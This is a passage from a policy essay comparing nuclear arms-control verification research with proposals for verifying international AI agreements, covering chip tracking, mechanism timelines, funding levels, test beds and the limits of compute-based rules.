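Data centres are in some respects easier to inspect than warheads. Cryptographers can make a zero-knowledge proof more convincing by repeating it many times. Marleau and colleagues expected each warhead measurement to take from tens of minutes to hours, and doubted that inspectors could make more than a few tens per object. By contrast, computers can rerun segments of AI training automatically. Inspectors also don't need the equivalent of a reference warhead, because they can recalculate a result from the declared data and code, although they need computers they can trust to do so.

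An AI agreement may also tolerate larger errors. A single hidden warhead could matter a great deal, whereas Baker and colleagues were concerned with thousands of chips running for months. But the acceptable error will shrink as developers learn to get the same capabilities from less compute. AI hardware and software also change quickly, so inspectors would have to keep updating their methods.

Undeclared sites are a problem in both fields, and checking declared warheads or training runs will not reveal them. After the 1991 Gulf War, it emerged that Iraq had pursued an undeclared nuclear weapons programme despite its inspection agreement with the IAEA. In 1997 the agency adopted a model agreement that gives inspectors wider access and has them look at all of a country's nuclear activity. More than 135 countries had signed agreements based on it by the time of the National Academies report.

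For AI, Baker and colleagues suggested tracking chips from factory to destruction by checking the location and owner of a random sample. Whistleblowers, suppliers' records and satellite images could provide further clues, although satellites may miss a well-hidden data centre and developers can spread training over many smaller sites. Chips already in use would be harder to trace than new ones, but inspectors might still be able to locate many of them and identify their owners.

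## Would the same kind of research programme work for AI?

AI researchers often borrow from nuclear arms control, but no AI paper appears to cite the 2021 report by name. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, strategy and institutions. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, asked which verification research has to start early, much as the committee did, but they do not cite its report. Judging whether the committee's advice suits AI therefore requires comparing its report with AI papers that were not written in response to it.

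### Baker's case for preparing early

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) came close to making the case for such a programme. It examined three kinds of nuclear agreement: promises not to acquire weapons, limits on the US and Soviet (later Russian) arsenals, and bans on testing. The strongest verification system for each kind had no known major failures, although these systems had faced only a few known attempts at serious cheating. Under weaker, earlier systems, inspectors concentrated on declared nuclear facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones.

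Baker expected three main problems with AI inspections. Chip owners would fear spying, the checks would cost money, and governments would lack laws and precedents for them. These problems would be no harder than those nuclear negotiators had managed before if researchers developed private, secure and affordable ways of checking chips, and governments set up a limited first system that they could expand quickly if political support grew. Nuclear verification also expanded in stages. International inspectors began with research reactors and eventually covered all of a state's nuclear facilities, and the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

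A problem counted as manageable if at least one nuclear system had handled one at least as hard. That is a generous test, because different nuclear systems handled different problems and an AI agreement might have to handle all of them at once. Baker also considered only the training of models on thousands of specialised chips, and thought governments would probably accept less of a burden for AI than for nuclear weapons as long as AI security remained a lower priority. Still, half of this advice is a call for research, which raises the questions of how long the research would take and who would do it.

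### How long the research might take

Scher and Thiergart estimated how long governments would need to design and introduce each of several dozen mechanisms. They rated a mechanism's feasibility "high" if they knew of no major technical obstacle, and "medium" if it needed some innovation that fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year. These are some of their estimates:

| Mechanism | Feasibility | Time needed |
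|---|---|---|
| Register of AI chips, their owners and locations | High | Under 1 year |
| Seals, cameras and other ways to reveal tampering | High | 1–5 years |
| Locating chips by how quickly they answer distant servers | High | 2–4 years |
| Software that checks how a deployed model is being used | Medium | 1–2 years |
| Protected parts of a chip that run only approved code | Medium | 1–4 years |
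| Secure processor added to each chip in a tamper-proof case | Medium | 2–5 years |
| Limits on use built into nearly all the world's AI chips | Medium | 2–6 years |

Scher and Thiergart had low confidence in most of these estimates. They also assumed that governments would respond as forcefully as the United States did after the attacks of 11 September 2001, so the estimates describe something close to the best case. Two years later, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judged in the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools were still not ready to deploy. This does not show that the estimates were wrong, since governments had not made the effort that Scher and Thiergart assumed.

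Governments would not necessarily have to wait for the technology. Scher and Thiergart argued that physical access can often substitute for it. Secure chips that report their own location were at least two years away, but inspectors could already visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras. They could also restrict the data connections leaving each group of, say, 128 chips. The group could still be used to answer users' questions, but it could not efficiently join a large training run elsewhere. Nobody would need to see the owner's code to enforce this restriction.

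This weakens the claim that an AI agreement is impossible without years of research. But governments with secrets are reluctant to grant access. David (in Somerville) thought a treaty pausing training today would probably mean shutting down data centres, and that better tools would let them reopen for permitted work. On this view, the main benefit of research is that countries would have to give up less when they sign an agreement.

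Two rival governments might need years of collaboration to build a data centre that both trust to rerun AI training, because each would worry that one of the many companies supplying the parts had hidden a backdoor. Scher and Thiergart thought that a determined government could build minimal versions of many verification mechanisms in months and robust ones in a few years, but that there might not be enough time if work began only after a catastrophe. The National Academies committee made the same argument about nuclear verification.

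### People and money

Very few people work on AI verification. Tom Milton estimated in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (2026) that about 15 engineers worldwide worked on it full-time in August 2026, spread over fewer than a dozen projects. Fewer than three projects had more than five full-time staff. Milton runs Amodo, a company in Sheffield that develops these tools, so he has a commercial interest in attracting money to the field. He also may not know of classified work. But Perrigo's *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (2026) also described the engineers as a small group.

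If a "medium" mechanism needed the full 200 experts for a year, 15 engineers would need more than 13 years to do the same work. Most mechanisms would presumably take less, but there are many of them. The National Academies committee was worried about a different kind of shortage, in which nuclear specialists were retiring from plants that had closed. The technology industry already employs many people who understand chips, machine learning and computer security, so an AI programme would mostly have to persuade them to change jobs.

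Milton estimated that less than £15 million, and possibly as little as £5 million, had been spent to date on technical research for international AI verification. The higher figure is roughly $20 million, about what NNSA's small warhead verification programme received in four years. Philanthropists have helped drive the research. Baker and colleagues cite Longview Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals on verification hardware and suggest that government AI institutes and DARPA could also fund research.

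Larger sums are available for other kinds of AI safety. Quinn reports in *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI* that the Alignment Project, led by the UK's AI Security Institute, is providing more than £27 million, £5.6 million of it from OpenAI, for an initial sixty projects. Its researchers study how to make AI systems behave as intended, which is a different problem from checking whether another country is keeping a promise. But this one round of funding exceeds Milton's estimate of all the money ever spent on AI verification.

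### Planning and steady funding

Independent researchers have produced the beginnings of a plan. Baker and colleagues listed the main unsolved problems, and Scher and Thiergart identified which work has to start early. Neither list commits an agency to fund the work. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposed that the US government set up a dedicated project to develop verification methods, partly through a defence contract with the chip designer NVIDIA. The aim was to preserve the option of slowing AI development by international agreement, even if the government was then building AI as fast as it could. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop verification tools.

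A British programme shows what can happen when research depends on the political outlook. The government-funded Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) originally hoped that its Safeguarded AI programme would lead countries to agree on a "gatekeeper" for checking AI systems. ARIA later decided that timely international consensus had become less likely, and turned to making society more resilient instead. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* had recommended the programme as a foreign partner for the proposed US project. ARIA's decision may well have been sensible, and the programme was never mainly about verifying treaties, but the National Academies committee wanted to protect nuclear research from this kind of change.

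### Test beds and red teams

Amodo is building a pilot in Sheffield to check that chips are running finished models for users rather than training new ones. Milton suggested that the AI Security Institute review it and try to disguise one kind of work as the other. For larger trials, he proposed the data centres in Britain's AI Growth Zones, areas the government has chosen for AI infrastructure. His precedent was a series of mock weapons inspections that Britain held at its own sensitive sites between 1988 and 1990 to see whether it could prove compliance without giving away secrets.

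ARIA is also funding a testing ground that Amodo is helping to build, due to open in early 2027. However, ARIA's *Scaling Trust* programme is about AI agents that negotiate with and check one another on behalf of their users. Some of the methods may carry over, but the testing ground is not meant for testing treaty inspections.

Researchers could set up an AI test bed more easily than a nuclear one because they would need ordinary chips rather than plutonium. The red team is harder to arrange. Milton thought early development could be public, but that serious attacks on the equipment would require the skills of a national cyber agency. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) recommended that the parties agree in advance which kind of cheating to test for, and that a panel trusted by both sides keep the methods secret but publish its conclusions and their margin of error. Without such tests,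 opponents of an agreement could present every imaginable trick as proof that verification would fail.

### Getting tools into use

Nuclear verification tools often stalled because no organisation was responsible for turning them into working equipment. AI verification tools might avoid this problem if they attract commercial customers. Companies already sell chips with some of the necessary security features, which protect customers' data. A business might also want proof that it was getting the AI model it had paid for. Baker and colleagues added that if the United States could check how foreign buyers used its chips, it might replace some sweeping export bans with narrower rules, and chip companies could sell more.

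Company records might provide the limited first system that Baker recommended in 2023. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) proposed that AI companies log all their compute and disclose what share they use to make models more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66 per cent to 20 per cent when a company slows down. They concluded that the basic version would be too easy to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of total compute, auditors could easily detect a reduction as large as the one in the example, but a gradual slowdown would be harder to confirm.

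### Working with rivals

In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear tests at each other's sites. Milton wants Britain to organise similar joint experiments for AI in 2027, and to put verification on the agenda of the AI summit in Geneva that year. Daley suggested that countries could start with parallel national exercises or unofficial ones. Cooperation would have technical as well as diplomatic value, since China would have little reason to trust inspection equipment that only Americans had designed and tested.

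### Is AI too different?

Hatz collected the usual criticisms of the nuclear analogy. AI has uses throughout the economy, it is digital and hard to detect, private groups do much of the research, experts disagree about the dangers, and nobody knows how fast it will develop. She replied that a comparison can be useful even when the two technologies are very different, because it gives researchers concepts to work with, makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and lets researchers learn from nuclear policies that would fail for AI.

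This is a good reason to study nuclear history, but a weaker reason to copy a nuclear institution, because copying depends more on the similarities. The most important similarity here is timing. If AI verification tools also take longer to develop than political openings last, the case for early research holds despite many of the differences between the technologies, although the programme itself may have to look quite different.

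The most obvious difference is that AI models change every few months, so a plan that looks 10 to 20 years ahead makes little sense. Daley noted that the experts who developed methods for monitoring a nuclear test ban worked for two decades, and argued that AI would need short cycles of testing and revision. But hardware changes more slowly, and Scher and Thiergart expected that new chips, once designed, would take more than a year to become a large share of those in use. A sensible AI programme might therefore revise its software tests every few months and plan its chips and secure buildings about five years ahead. Even that might not be enough, since Scher and Thiergart doubted that their mechanisms would withstand a superintelligent AI.

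*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas companies are driving AI and may undervalue national interests. But nuclear inspectors have long worked in civilian plants, and negotiators had to protect commercial secrets there too. A bigger problem is that companies have much of the equipment and expertise that the researchers would need, so NNSA's heavy reliance on national laboratories would be a poor model for AI.

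### Research without a treaty

No AI treaty or inspectorate exists, so engineers have no set requirements to build to. Baker and colleagues partly answered this by arguing that most rules would pose the same basic problem of identifying the models, data and code that a developer used. Researchers can work on that before anyone has agreed on the rules. Many of the same tools would also help a government regulate domestic companies, which would have fewer resources for cheating than a foreign state.

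Engineers would still not know how good their tools had to be. Daley gave the example of the test ban negotiations in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The two sides did not agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. Better seismology might have narrowed the disagreement, but each government would still have had to decide what risk to take.

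Better technology can make agreement harder. The data inspectors collect to check compliance may also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country could mobilise its chips, and AI is making such things easier to infer. Daley feared that governments would then release less data, which would leave more doubt about compliance and lead the other side to demand more access. He therefore wanted researchers to measure how much sensitive information each method reveals, as well as what violations it detects. That would be a useful addition to the committee's recommendations.

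### The missing signature

Fujimoto and Benz argued that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that independent experts can check, and that AI has nothing comparable. For example, the treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned one Soviet missile but not another that looked the same from outside, and inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons. No instrument can show in advance that an AI model will cause harm. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside these models, but Fujimoto and Benz did not think the researchers' methods could yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

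The objection is strongest for an agreement about what AI models are able or likely to do. It is weaker for an agreement about compute, because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. But chips are harder to find than uranium or plutonium, which give off radiation. Scher and Thiergart thought that inspectors might be able to detect a secret site with more than 50,000 AI chips, but that a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000. It could then link 20 such clusters for one large training run. If this cost 30 per cent more than using a single site, a government intent on cheating could easily afford it.

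### Falling costs

A limit on compute also becomes less useful as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart used an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability was falling about threefold a year. At that rate, a training run that needed 10,000 chips would need about 1,100 two years later.

After five years it would need only about 40 chips, and inspectors could not track every group that small in the world. The number needed could also fall faster than this. Scher and Thiergart noted that better training methods come largely from ordinary research and engineering, which AI may be able to take over relatively early.

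An agreement could still cover the most advanced models, because developers with the most compute benefit from the same improvements and will probably stay ahead. Daley regarded large training runs as a useful warning sign for the near term, but not as a permanent measure of what AI can do. Some newer models gain abilities by computing for longer when they answer a question, without new training. Researchers would therefore need to keep studying which limits still made sense. Nuclear verification has no close equivalent to this task, because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall every year.

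### The record of warhead research

Governments have paid for research on warhead confirmation since at least the 1990s, but no treaty has yet used the results. Sceptics could reasonably expect the same of AI verification research. The methods from test ban research, however, became the basis of a worldwide network of about 300 sensor stations, which detects nuclear explosions even though the test ban treaty has never come into force.

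The stations give governments information they want whether or not there is a treaty, whereas a warhead confirmation device is of little use until two countries agree to inspect each other's weapons. Many AI tools are more like the stations, since companies and regulators could use them now. But a treaty would need equipment that can withstand a foreign government willing to spend billions of dollars on defeating it. Ordinary customers do not need that level of security, so governments or philanthropists would probably have to pay for it.
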